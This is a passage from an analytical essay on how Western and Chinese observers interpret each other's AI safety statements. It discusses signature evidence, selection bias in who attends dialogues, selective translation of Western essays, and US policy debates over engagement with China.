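Repeat signatures add little evidence, because somebody who signs the first statement for the foreign contacts will probably sign the next four for the same reason. Five signatures would raise the figure from 40 to 62 per cent if they were independent, so the actual increase is smaller. Yao's name on all five IDAIS statements is only slightly stronger evidence than his name on one or two. His blunt warnings in Shanghai, well before Xi took up the subject in public, are better evidence than the signatures.

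Real people also have mixed motives, and nobody knows the true numbers. McGuire would presumably start by assuming far fewer than 40 sincere experts, and Singer more than 40. Even knowing that an expert was sincere would not show that the government was listening.

### Whom foreigners meet

The Chinese participants foreigners meet in AI safety dialogues usually speak English, have permission to travel, and were invited because they already worry about AI. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what other Chinese scientists think. Foreigners who then turn to Concordia AI for confirmation may be hearing from much the same circle.

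An older post on the forum LessWrong, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, makes this point more harshly, arguing that Chinese scientists have learned which words appeal to Western journals and colleagues. It reports that the people on China's online AI safety forums were mostly expatriates or living abroad, and that they wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. The post is a poor guide to the present, when Party publications discuss loss of control and senior scientists warn about AI in Chinese, but its warning about fluent English speakers still holds.

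Company engineers, who now find it harder to travel, may think quite differently from professors. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He says they expect American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security, and plan to build on the results. A foreigner who had spoken only to Yao could easily miss this attitude. It matters because company engineers decide how much safety work goes into a model.

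Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that Americans who take Beijing's priorities for the whole range of Chinese concerns will miss critics of the government such as Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua law professor who had criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway. When Lao later warned about a national online identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Wang also distrusts polls such as a KPMG survey in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 35 per cent of Americans, said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, because Chinese respondents live with heavy censorship of arguments that run against state goals.

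The choice of who speaks can also make China look less concerned than it is. McGuire's main example is Geneva, where Beijing chose to send diplomats. They were there to present the government's position, so their complaints about chips are little evidence of what Yao or Zhou Bowen would have told the American technical experts.

### Chinese readings of Western warnings

Chinese audiences make similar mistakes about the West. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources on four American essays about advanced AI. It called the coverage sympathetic, although it found that 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essay they described. A neutral summary is weak evidence of sympathy, because a writer may summarise an essay only to attract readers.

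All four essays discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it. For an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the figure was 18 per cent. One financial news site translated almost the whole essay but left out the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. According to AI Frontiers, editors probably made these cuts without instructions from the state.

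A Chinese reader of such a translation may see Amodei as a worried technologist and never learn that he also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Chinese officials know his position on chips and may dismiss his worry as a pretext. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. This is McGuire's argument in reverse, and it has the same flaw, since Amodei can sincerely fear AI and also want his country to stay ahead.

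Chan recalls that some Chinese commentators once had a similar suspicion about climate policy, calling it a "low-carbon conspiracy" to slow the country's growth. Such talk stopped after 2011, when clean technology became central to a five-year plan, though Chan leaves open whether censors helped. He attributes much of the change to a four-year study by 12 Chinese government agencies, published in 2006, which found that climate change already threatened China's food supply. Chinese evidence of harm to China may have persuaded leaders where foreign appeals had failed. The parallel with AI is limited because solar panels and electric cars also earned China a great deal of money, which AI safeguards are unlikely to do.

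### Disputes about facts and disputes about policy

Some of these disagreements are factual, and better evidence could settle them. McGuire writes that China "has long sought such a dialogue" on AI safety. Gewirtz, who also worked on China in Biden's White House, recalls that Beijing at first gave the idea "the cold shoulder" and agreed only after seeing little downside. The two may have different periods in mind, but official records could show who asked first. If Beijing was reluctant at first, it is less likely to have seen the talks as a route to American chips.

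Singer and McGuire describe the Geneva talks in almost the same way but disagree about whether anything has changed since. Singer's case will look stronger if China sends people who test models to the next full round, and McGuire's will if it again sends only diplomats and trade officials.

Singer and McGuire disagree less about policy than about how to read Chinese safety statements. Both reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises, and both would accept a narrow dialogue about extreme risks. McGuire would combine that dialogue with "maximum pressure", tightening export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24, so that Beijing feared American AI enough to negotiate. His plan depends on a guess about how China would react, and someone who shares his view of Chinese motives could still expect the pressure to backfire.

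Observers can support engagement without trusting Chinese safety statements. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's participation may be more for show than substance, but they want the United States to join international talks on AI rules so that China does not write them alone. Sheehan wants the two countries to discuss how they test models because a dangerous Chinese model would be a problem for everyone, whatever its developers believed about safety.

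American politics gives people a reason to prefer one reading of Chinese safety statements over another. Sacks says Western commentators use the claim that China protects only the Party as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States. Thompson often hears a related argument, that America cannot slow down because China never will. Emily Otto, who took part in the Center for European Policy Analysis collection, thinks both countries have an interest in keeping control of AI, but she would not wait for China to impose the same ban before forbidding American laboratories to fully automate their own research.
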